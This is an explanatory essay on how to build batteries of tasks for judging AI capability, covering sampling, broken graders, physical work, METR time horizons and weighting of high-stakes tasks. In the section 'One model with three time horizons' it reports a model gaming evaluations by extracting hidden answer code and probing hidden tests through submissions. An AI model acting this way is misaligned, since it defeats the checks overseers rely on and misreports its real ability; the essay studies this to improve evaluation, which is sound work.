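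A third battery, APEX-Agents, has tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Its designers deliberately added duplicate files and unrelated projects to the folders a model works in. The best score in February 2026 was 30%. The difference from GDPval may not be due to the clutter alone, because the designers also revised tasks to make them harder for models. Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how far these revisions made the tasks unlike ordinary work.

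Brand and Burnham conclude that even top scores on all three benchmarks would not show that AI can automate a digital profession, because every task is self-contained and ends after one attempt. A company could fairly cite 74% on GDPval as evidence that a model produces good documents from complete instructions, but it would be misleading to treat that score as evidence about remote work in general.

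### Which work gets tested too often

Mazeika and colleagues compared earlier agent benchmarks with the mix of jobs on Upwork. The benchmarks consisted mostly of software engineering and web-based research and writing, which account for a much smaller share of freelance work. The comparison covers only freelancing, so it can't show how well those benchmarks represent employees' work.

Over-representing one kind of work can greatly change a score. Suppose software and writing make up 20% of a market, and a system completes 60% of those projects but only 5% of everything else. It would complete 16% of the market's projects but score 54.5% on a battery that is 90% software and writing. A tester can correct this by reweighting the results, but only if the battery contains enough of the under-represented work to measure the system's performance on it.

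The same problem affects benchmarks built around risks. Caban cites an analysis that matched 194,955 benchmark questions to the capabilities named in the European Union's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and none concerned self-replication or evading human oversight.

### Sampling from what people ask AI systems to do

AI companies can easily sample tasks from the logs of people's conversations with their models. These logs contain real requests in users' own words, including the vague instructions and missing context that test designers tend to fix. But people stop asking for help with things a model does badly, so the logs underrepresent those tasks.

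Suppose an office has 1,000 tasks, half of them letters and half of them accounts to reconcile. A model succeeds at 90% of the letters and 20% of the accounts, or 55% overall. Staff learn this and give it 450 letters and only 50 sets of accounts, so its logged success rate is 83%. A new model then raises the success rate on accounts to 60%. The rate across all 1,000 tasks rises 20 points, to 75%, but the logged rate rises only 4 points, to 87%, until staff notice and change their habits.

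Patwardhan and colleagues call usage patterns a lagging indicator because new technologies can take years to spread through an economy. They still drew on usage studies when designing GDPval, to help cover areas where adoption is only beginning. This seems a good compromise. Logs are an excellent source of realistic wording, but task weights should come from records of the work itself, including work nobody has yet given to a machine.

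### Passing a test by doing nothing

A realistic task is no use if the scoring is broken. Caban describes a review of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, which found flawed tasks in seven, flawed scoring in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten. In one set of airline booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38%.

An agent that does nothing can pass a task when the correct response is to refuse. If a customer asks for a refund that the airline's rules forbid, the booking should stay as it is, so a grader that checks only the booking will pass both a careful refusal and no response at all. Suppose a do-nothing agent passes 38 of every 100 tasks, and another system passes 60, including those 38. That system has passed only 22 of the other 62, or 35%. Refusals are still worth testing, because an eager agent might grant the refund. But the grader should also check that the agent explained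 the decision, and the designer should publish the do-nothing score alongside the other scores.

Agent benchmarks often use a language model to play the customer, which creates another gap between the test and real life. Caban describes a study in which Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers were more polite and asked more questions than real ones. Testing with them made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Agents also did consistently worse with speakers of African American English than with speakers of standard American English, a difference that an average over simulated customers could easily hide.

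Caban proposes multiplying the shares of validity preserved at each stage of a test. If the tasks preserve 70%, the simulated users 80% and the grading 75%, the result is at most 42% valid. The formula is useful for showing how errors build up, but the 42% is more precise than anyone's knowledge of the stages. Caban presents the formula as a rule of thumb and could not measure the grading stage for any of the benchmarks examined.

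### Rating what a task demands

A tester can also describe tasks by the abilities they require and use that description to predict performance on tasks outside the battery. Prunty and colleagues compare this to the high jump. If we know that an athlete can clear two metres, we can predict what will happen at three. Her success rate of 85% is little help unless we also know the heights of the bars.

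Their method builds on an earlier framework called ADeLe. Experts write a scale for each ability, from 0 (not needed) to 5 (a level only a small minority of people have). A language model uses these scales to rate thousands of existing benchmark questions. The testers then estimate each AI system's level on each ability from where its performance breaks down as the demands rise. Each question gets a *demand profile* and each system gets a capability profile, on the same scales.

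Suppose drawing up a hospital rota requires level 4 in planning, 3 in memory and 1 in understanding other people. A system has levels 2, 5 and 4 in these abilities. Its average of 3.7 is well above the task's average of 2.7, but the profiles predict that it will fail because it can't plan well enough. An ordinary benchmark average would hide this weakness.

There is still little evidence that such predictions work for actual jobs. Prunty and colleagues checked their method on simulated agents with known capabilities. This shows that the statistics can recover a capability profile when one exists, but a real system's failures may not follow the 18 scales. Using a language model to rate questions meant for language models also looks circular. Prunty and colleagues reply that the model only applies scales written by people, and studies have found that models agree well with human experts on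 this task. This only partly answers the objection, because a model could still misjudge how demanding a question is for a system unlike itself.

The bigger obstacle is getting demand profiles for real work. Prunty and colleagues found it impractical to have employees rate every instance of what they do, so they asked how important each ability was instead. To estimate how much of a job a system can do, even a tester with perfect profiles would still have to sample the work to learn how often each demand comes up. Profiles are more useful for checking a battery than for replacing one. If the insurance office's disputed claims often need level 4 planning and none of the 50 in the sample do, the designer should draw more disputed claims before testing.

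## Whether physical work belongs in the battery

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both leave out physical work, which is sensible for benchmarks that grade files. Leaving it out of a test for generality needs a better reason. If the claim of generality covers everything people can do, a system that can't boil an egg has an obvious gap, and the test's designer has to include physical tasks or explain why they don't count.

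### Why many definitions leave the body out

Morris and colleagues found that most definitions of AGI cover only cognitive (non-physical) tasks. Their own scheme treats physical skills as optional. They accept that a system may need experience of the physical world to learn some of what cognitive tasks require. That would affect how developers build an AGI, but it wouldn't require a physical test in the battery, because a system without that experience would fail the cognitive tasks.

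*A Definition of AGI* also excludes physical abilities, because it aims to measure the mind rather than its "actuators or sensors". It uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that can do almost all human tasks, including physical ones, well and cheaply enough to make human labour obsolete.

The best argument for leaving physical work out of the battery is that someone who loses the use of their arms and legs can no longer cook but is still generally intelligent. If a person doesn't need a working body to count as general, it seems arbitrary to require one of a machine.

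Blind and deaf people are generally intelligent, yet the battery in *A Definition of AGI* takes away many points from a system that can't see or hear. It also includes a small test of how quickly and accurately a system moves a mouse pointer. So the paper doesn't really separate the mind from its sensors and actuators, because it includes the ones that a computer usually has.

The argument also shows less than it seems to, because a machine without a body may lack practical knowledge that a paralysed person has. A paralysed person usually knows a lot about kitchens and could talk a friend through making an omelette in one they had never seen.

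### The coffee test and the random kitchen

The best-known physical test began as a prediction. In a 2007 interview, republished by ABC News as *Three Minutes With Steve Wozniak*, the Apple co-founder said that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". He argued that making coffee depends on 10 or 20 years of learning that people forget they did. The robot would have to walk to a house, open the door properly, turn back after going the wrong way, and find what it needs. Wozniak later became more hopeful. Assembly Magazine reports that he challenged inventors to build a robot that could walk into his house in Silicon Valley and brew a perfect cup.

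The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus turned this into a harder test in 2022, after Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus offered Musk a bet on five tasks, and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched his stake. One task was to work as a competent cook in "any old random kitchen" (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). The others were understanding films, understanding novels, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code and converting mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. According to The Next Web (2022), Marcus ordered the tasks from the easiest for most people to those that need expertise, and cooking came third.

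This task tests generality because the kitchen is unfamiliar. A machine can make excellent coffee when the beans and water are in fixed positions, but a cook in a stranger's kitchen has to work out which drawer holds the knives and what to use in place of a missing pan.

Marcus has since made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on a new set of tasks that leaves out cooking and other physical work. Marcus explains that they didn't want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, or on robotics, which Brundage had followed less closely. These are good reasons to leave physical tasks out of a bet, but they don't show that cooking is irrelevant to general intelligence. Although Marcus is known for a physical test, he also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, a 33-author paper whose battery has almost no physical tasks.

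### How much work a digital battery misses

The strongest reason to include physical tasks is that so much of what people do is physical. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment and average pay for 22 broad groups of occupations, and its May 2023 survey covered about 152 million jobs. The table gives totals for the groups that a digital battery would miss, under three ways of classifying jobs that mix physical and desk work. The last column shows the overall score of a hypothetical system that can do 80% of digital work and 10% of physical work, with every job counting equally.

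| Groups classed as physical | Share of jobs | Share of wages | Invented system's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food service, cleaning, farming, construction, repair, production and transport | 35% | 24% | 56% |
| Those, plus healthcare, personal care, police, fire and security | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| Those, plus teaching and sales | 64% | 53% | 35% |

The invented system can do "most" work only if nurses and police officers count as digital rather than physical workers. Neither classification is right for everyone in a group. A nurse updates records and also turns patients over in bed, while some healthcare workers rarely touch a patient. Dividing each job's hours between digital and physical work would give a better estimate than classifying whole groups.

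The table probably leaves out some physical work, because the survey excludes self-employed people and most farm workers. The survey also covers only paid jobs, so it misses the cooking, cleaning and childcare that people do at home.

A designer testing OpenAI's definition can't ignore physical tasks. Morris and colleagues suggest that OpenAI didn't mean to include robotics, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. But this is weak evidence, because a company can stop working on part of a goal without changing the goal. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition of AGI also referred to work in the world, describing systems usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence.

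Someone who claims that a system matches the human mind can reasonably leave lifting and carrying out of the battery, as long as the claim includes the word "cognitive" and nobody later uses it to predict the end of paid work.

### Two forecasting questions with different batteries

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has one question about AGI with a physical test and another without. Anthony (2020) wrote the one without, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The four tests for "weakly general" AI below come from the original wording, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the Metaculus question with a physical test, lists the tests for the "first general" AI.

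| | "Weakly general" AI | "First general" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test good enough for the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for human-like chat programs | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas, which test what a pronoun refers to | 90% average on a large set of exam-style questions by Hendrycks and colleagues |
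| Mathematics or coding | Match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT maths section, from images of the pages | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions |
| Who can pass each test | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |

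The wording has changed over time. The Manifold copy requires a 90% average on the exam-style questions and at least 75% on every subject, but a March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* requires only the 90% average.

By mid-2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the weakly general system was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of forecasts ran from September 2026 to November 2029. For the first general system, the median was 8 November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

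Besides physical work, the "first general" question has a harder conversation test and requires expert knowledge and programming, so the gap of three years and two months can't be read as the time forecasters expect robots to need to catch up. The question also leaves out the video game on the weaker list, so a system could in principle meet the "first general" definition without meeting the "weakly general" one.

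Suppose a forecaster expects AI to pass the long Turing test in 2031 and assemble the car in 2029. Removing the car wouldn't change their date. If they expected the car in 2034, removing it would bring their date forward by three years. The medians don't show which case is more common.

Adding any test to a list also pushes the forecast date back, because it is uncertain when each test will be passed. If two tests each have an independent 50% chance of being passed by 2030, there is a 25% chance that both will be. To isolate the effect of the physical test, Metaculus would have to ask about the same list twice, with and without the car.

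The gap has also narrowed quickly. In late October 2025, the medians were 17 October 2027 and June 2033, more than five and a half years apart. The weakly general date has since moved by only six weeks, while the other is now about two and a half years earlier. Forecasters may have become more optimistic about robots, or about any of the other tests.

The assembly test is easier than it first appears because one successful demonstration is enough. A robot that succeeds in only 5% of attempts would have a 92% chance of passing at least once in 50 tries ($1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$). The question can also resolve without a public demonstration if the developers state confidently and credibly that their system meets the criteria. Marcus's cooking test sets a much higher standard because a competent cook has to be reliable.

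In another way, the test is stricter than it looks, because both questions require a single unified system. The example in this one is a system that can report its progress while it builds the car, so connecting a chatbot to a separate robot controller might not count.

### What robots did in unfamiliar rooms

Robotics researchers have started to test systems in places the systems weren't trained in. *π0.5* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a model that controls wheeled, two-armed robots doing chores such as putting dishes in a sink and tidying a bedroom, in homes that weren't in the training data. The researchers scored the robots on how many steps of each chore they completed. A model trained on data from about 100 places did roughly as well as one that had also trained in the test rooms, which is impressive evidence that such skills can transfer. But the company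 that built the model chose these few chores, and tidying away dishes is much easier than cooking.

The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge covered a wider range of work, with 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation. Entrants had 10,000 recorded demonstrations of those tasks to train their systems on, and the organisers then tested the systems on new arrangements of the objects. The winning team scored 26%, even with partial credit for unfinished tasks. Robots have probably improved since then, but the challenge was a much easier test than Marcus's random kitchen because the system had trained on the same tasks.

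### Cost, repeatability and hardware

A tester can run a thousand copies of a digital task overnight, but 100 attempts at a physical chore take 33 hours if the robot needs ten minutes for each attempt and someone needs ten more to reset the room. If the robot succeeds half the time, the standard error is 5 percentage points, which is reasonable for that chore in that room. But Brunswik's objection applies here too, because 100 attempts in one kitchen reveal little about other kitchens. Two attempts in each of 50 kitchens would be far more informative, though also much more expensive.

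Real rooms are also hard to reset exactly. A mug ends up slightly further from the edge, the light changes, or the robot's gripper wears down. A simulation can start from the same state every time, but it may misrepresent friction or the way cloth folds, for example, so its results may not carry over to real rooms.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compares models without standardizing conditions across laboratories. Evaluators at seven academic institutions chose their own scenes and tasks, then ran two models one after the other without knowing which was which. More than 600 comparisons produced a ranking of seven models. This is a good way to find out which model is better across many settings, but a ranking can't show whether even the best one is good enough to work as a cook.

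When a robot drops an egg, the cause could be a bad decision or a clumsy gripper. All the institutions used the same type of robot, which helps with this problem. The Metaculus question instead allows the system "appropriate actuators", but the result then depends partly on how much the developer spends on the robot.

A tester can estimate how much the hardware limits the model by having a person operate the same robot remotely, using only its cameras. Suppose the person makes coffee in 90% of attempts and the model in 40%. The robot can do the task, so most of the model's failures come from the model. If the person manages only 45%, the tester has learned very little about the model's potential, because the robot or its controls may be the main obstacle. Remote control is awkward, so even a skilled operator may fail at things the robot could do under better control.

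The test could also do without a robot. A person wearing a camera could stand in an unfamiliar kitchen and follow the AI system's instructions without adding ideas of their own. This would be a cheap way to test whether the system understands kitchens, and it treats the system much like the paralysed person directing a friend. It wouldn't test manual skills, such as feeling when dough is ready, so passing would support the claim that the system knows how to run a kitchen, but not that it can work in one.

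## Including projects that take days or have no fixed answer

As with robot trials, each attempt at a long project is expensive and produces only one result. If a designer pays three professionals $100 an hour to try each of 50 tasks, the human baseline costs $3,750 when each task takes 15 minutes and $600,000 when each takes a 40-hour week.

Grading is another reason test batteries tend to contain mostly short tasks with one right answer. A script can check a short piece of code in seconds, but a person has to read a research plan, and a second reader may disagree with the first. Much skilled work, however, consists of projects that last for days and start from a vague request.

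### How METR turns task length into a score

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks chosen to capture skills needed for research or software engineering.

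The first step is to time people on each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes timing contractors who average about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system and work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If three people take 1, 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 2.5 hours and the ordinary average is 3.7.

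The system then attempts each task six times, and software scores the results. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to the success rates:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the length at which that chance is 50%, and $b$ is how steeply success falls each time the length doubles. With $h$ at 4 hours and $b$ at 0.7, the system has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and an 80% time horizon of about 1 hour, so anyone quoting a horizon should also give the success rate.

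A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, and AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, so it isn't 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learned which tasks were in the first third could rely on it for those.

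The human times are also for people who are new to the project, such as freelancers or recent hires. Someone who already knows the code may need much less time, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a system can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

### Few long tasks, and even fewer timed ones

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

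Five tasks are too few to estimate a system's success rate precisely. If a system passes three of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar tasks runs from about 15% to 95%. Passing 30 out of 50 would narrow that to between 45% and 74%. Repeating each of the five tasks six times doesn't solve the problem, and neither would adding graders to GDPval, which has only five tasks per occupation.

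Fitting a curve helps because results on shorter tasks also inform the estimate, but only if the curve keeps the same shape for long tasks. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Values below that limit are also very uncertain. In METR's January figures, the horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. METR later corrected an error in its fitting method that had affected its measurements.

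The choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR changed the suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 and one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, though neither model had changed. METR attributes such differences mainly to the new tasks and to chance. It thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

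One of two later reanalyses, ErnestScribbler's (2026) *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined the human task times, which METR treats as exact. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR's average leaves out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend is therefore much better established than any single model's horizon. However, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler had no data to test for this bias.

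*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, argues that if software has to mark a benchmark, the benchmark tends to consist of clear-cut tasks. Even a precise horizon may therefore describe unusually tidy work.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that each doubling in length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Using results for 26 AI systems, he found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a designer set tiers at 3 minutes, 30 minutes and 5 hours, the first two would be close together in difficulty and the third would be much harder to reach.

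### One model with three time horizons

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that it couldn't measure the model's time horizon robustly. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

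| How METR counts the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a system's success rate. For example, a system might pass three out of ten long tasks honestly, fail three and cheat on the other four. Its success rate would be 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester drops those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success.

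Counting the attempts as failures makes the most sense for a claim about useful work, because a client who asked for a working program gets nothing of value from one that only prints the expected test results. But the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating, so this rule can underestimate its ability. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in that row extends to more than five years of full-time work.

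METR instead relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also suspects that the wording of tasks and prompts affects how much a model cheats. A designer can at least state clearly which shortcuts are forbidden, have people check suspicious runs, and publish the score under each rule.

### Tasks as long as a working week

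In November, METR released a new suite that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

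This is a major improvement over a suite that stopped being reliable at 16 hours, but the times for the longest tasks are still estimates. If these estimates were off by as much as ErnestScribbler considered, a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

Models did poorly on the open-ended tasks, by contrast. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

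The first result is striking but needs a comparison. Many of the researchers' own ideas for evaluations may also be useless, so the same reviewers should score human proposals without knowing who wrote them. The number of proposals also matters, because a short run of failures is only weak evidence that a system never succeeds.

### From test suites to work inside AI companies

OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often AI agents succeed at the work of the companies' own researchers. Naam uses these figures to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He puts the 80% time horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The horizons he extrapolates from benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

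Part of this gap comes from how each side measures human time. Naam notes that an expert in a field may be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled people whose work METR measures. If the full factor of ten applied, OpenAI's 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. The two sides also define success differently, and an agent can pass an automatic test with work that a colleague would send back. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when testers judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm.

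Naam accepts that the charts may be accurate about the benchmark, and METR says its horizons don't describe whole jobs. His evidence is therefore a good reason not to read "a week" on the chart as a week of an employee's work, but it doesn't show that METR measured its tasks wrongly.

TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives more of OpenAI's figures, which are the company's own estimates:

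| OpenAI research assignments | Finished without human intervention, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

In the October figures, agents' success rate was only 11 points lower on assignments about twice as long. It varied much more by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25% of those to write software for running finished models. A battery with many long tasks of one type could therefore be less informative than one with fewer long tasks of several types.

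Results on software tasks may carry over even less well to other fields. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, but from different starting levels. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The way models are trained may be one reason. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

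A tester should measure and report each field separately. If a system's horizon is 16 hours in coding, 2 hours in financial analysis and 10 minutes in video editing, the geometric mean is 1 hour 45 minutes. That figure is about right for financial analysis, but far too low for coding and far too high for video editing.

### Can short tasks stand in for a long project?

METR doesn't count a string of unrelated steps as a long task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at once. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes. Testing a system on each step separately and calculating its chance of completing the whole project would take less work, but it wouldn't test whether the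 system can use what it learned in earlier steps.

Even for connected work, short tasks don't show how well a system would do on longer ones. The table compares the earlier logistic curve with a simple model in which the system has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. Both have a 50% time horizon of four hours.

| Length of task | Logistic curve | Constant risk per hour |
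|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 40 hours | 9% | 0.1% |

The curves are within a few points of each other for tasks of up to four hours, so they would be hard to tell apart using only short tasks. At 40 hours, one predicts about 90 times as many successes as the other.

Results on real projects could be better or worse than either curve predicts. A system that notices its mistakes can go back and fix them, which a short test may not give it time to do. But the tenth step of a project starts from whatever the system produced in the first nine, while a short test starts from clean inputs. METR observed in 2025 that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps, a weakness that combining the scores of separate steps would hide.

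A designer can measure the weakness by testing the same work as a full project and as separate stages. Suppose a project has ten stages, and a system passes each one 95% of the time when it starts from a correct version of the previous stage. If failures are independent, it should complete the whole project about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$). If it completes only 35%, carrying its own work forward probably accounts for the 25-point gap. The designer needs only a modest number of full projects for this comparison and can use the separate stages, which are quicker to run, to find where the system fails.

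### Other ways to test long work

A time horizon is only one way to measure long work, and other methods suit different claims.

| Method | What it measures | Who or what grades it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated business | Money earned over months of simulated trading | The simulation's accounts |
| Computer-use suite | Whether the system gets ordinary software into the required final state | Usually a script that inspects files and settings |
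| Open-ended research | Whether the result is correct, new and useful | Experts in the field |
| One large project | Whether the system can finish a particular big job | Existing tests, then the people who maintain and use the result |

A simulated shop is a quick way to test whether a system can stick to a sensible plan, because a year of trading can run in hours. The decisions are connected, since an order placed in January affects how much money the system has in March. The final balance is easy to grade but can be misleading. If a system makes $10,000 in each of nine runs and goes bankrupt in the tenth, its median profit is still $10,000. The designer should publish every run and check how the system made its money, because it may have found a flaw in the simulation, such as a supplier who never sends a bill.

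Computer-use tasks test whether a system can work with the programs people use, for example by finding figures in an email, updating a spreadsheet and booking a meeting. A script that checks only the spreadsheet and the calendar would pass a system that also deleted half the inbox. It would also fail a system that found a sensible solution the script's author hadn't considered. The grading should cover unwanted side effects, and a person should review a sample of both passes and failures.

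A single large project can take far longer than any task in a suite. Translating a large program into another programming language might take a team months, and much of the grading can rely on the program's existing tests. Such a project is unusual among long projects because the old program already specifies what the new one should do. The tests may still miss problems such as code that nobody can maintain.

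One successful project doesn't show how often an AI system would succeed. If 20 companies attempt such a project and only the one that succeeds announces it, the public sees one success and no failures. A company that wants its project to count as evidence should announce it before starting, then report how many attempts it made, how much they cost and what work people did on them.

### Grading work that has no fixed answer

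Reviewers of open-ended work should agree on their criteria before they see any results. For a research report, they might check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, whether another researcher could repeat the work, and whether the finding is new. The test designer should mix human reports with the AI system's and hide who wrote each one, so that reviewers apply the same standard to both.

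The designer then needs to know how often reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers each accept 90% of reports. If they decided at random, they would still agree 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). If they actually agree on 85%, a standard measure called Cohen's kappa gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.17$$

where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. So 85% sounds good but is hardly better than chance. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of this kind. For a similar statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, Caban recommends at least 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 when the score will decide whether to deploy a system.

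High agreement among reviewers doesn't prove that their grades are right. They might all prefer polished writing and miss the same error in the analysis. For some projects, the designer can check later whether other researchers replicated the finding or the client used the plan. This takes months, but it provides evidence that a second panel of reviewers can't.

Using a language model as the reviewer would make grading cheaper and more consistent, but in METR's new suite, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. A designer could still use a model to check references or arithmetic, after comparing it with human reviewers on those checks, and leave experts to judge whether the work is any good.

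### Partial credit and the hours that remain

Scoring a week-long project only as a pass or a fail throws away a lot of information. Partial credit recovers some of it, but the points should reflect the work involved. Suppose a 40-hour project has ten checkpoints, the last two take half the time, and a system reaches the first eight. The system scores 80% if every checkpoint counts equally, but 50% if checkpoints are weighted by hours.

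Both figures assume the finished parts are sound. TechRadar reports that assignments at OpenAI that appear complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct. A better test is to give the unfinished project to a professional and measure how long they take to complete it. If they take 25 hours, including finding and fixing the system's mistakes, the system has saved 15 of the 40 hours, or 37.5%.

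Evaluators should report partial credit alongside the share of projects the system completed, not instead of it. Ten checkpoints in one project should not count as ten independent tasks, because an early mistake can ruin all the later work.

### Questions, changes of plan and human help

People usually ask questions before starting a long project. If the client doesn't specify a currency, for example, a system that can't ask has to guess, and its score depends partly on luck. The designer can write down in advance what the client knows and have a person answer questions using only those facts. The people who set the human baseline should have the same client. Each answer should also carry a penalty, such as a small charge or a delay, so that a system can't ask about every detail until the client has done most of the thinking.

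Goals can change during real projects. A client might read the first draft of a report and decide it should be written for the public instead of specialists. Testers can introduce the same change for every system and person, and grade whether they revise everything it affects. They should introduce it after a particular stage of the project rather than after a set number of hours, because a fast AI system could finish before then.

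Human help is the hardest of these to standardise, since one sentence from an expert can save a week of work. The tester should keep a record of all help and separate answers about what the client wants from advice about how to do the job. Success rates can then be reported for each amount of help:

| Advice allowed on a 40-hour project | Projects completed (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
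| Up to 1 hour | 45% |
| Up to 4 hours | 75% |

A company that already employs experts might reasonably care most about the last row, since four hours of advice is worth giving for a good chance of saving a week. Only the first row is relevant to a claim that the system can carry out long projects on its own.

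## Weighting rare and high-stakes tasks

A 40-hour project and a five-minute query can each appear in a battery as one task. Unless the designer decides otherwise, they count equally, and so do a failure that wastes a minute and one that costs a life. A weighted score makes the designer's decision explicit:

$$S = \sum_i w_i\, p_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here $p_i$ is the system's success rate on one group of tasks and $w_i$ is that group's weight.

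### One system with five scores

Imagine an AI system that answers a medical advice line. Routine calls make up 99% of the total, and the system handles 98% of them correctly. The other 1% are unusual, such as early meningitis that looks like flu, and the system handles 40% of those correctly. A failure on an unusual call does 200 times as much harm as a failure on a routine one. An unusual call also takes a person ten times as long and needs a specialist who earns three times as much per hour.

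| Weights based on | Share of weight on unusual calls | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1% | 97.4% |
| Hours | 9% | 92.7% |
| Pay (hours times hourly wage) | 23% | 84.5% |
| Equal shares for the two groups | 50% | 69.0% |
| Stakes (frequency times the harm of a failure) | 67% | 59.2% |

In 1,000 calls, the system fails on about 20 routine calls and 6 unusual ones, and those 6 cause 98% of the harm. Making it perfect on routine calls would raise the frequency score by 2 points and the stakes score by 0.7. Raising its success on unusual calls from 40% to 60% would add 0.2 points to the frequency score and 13 to the stakes score. The choice of weights therefore also affects what developers work on.

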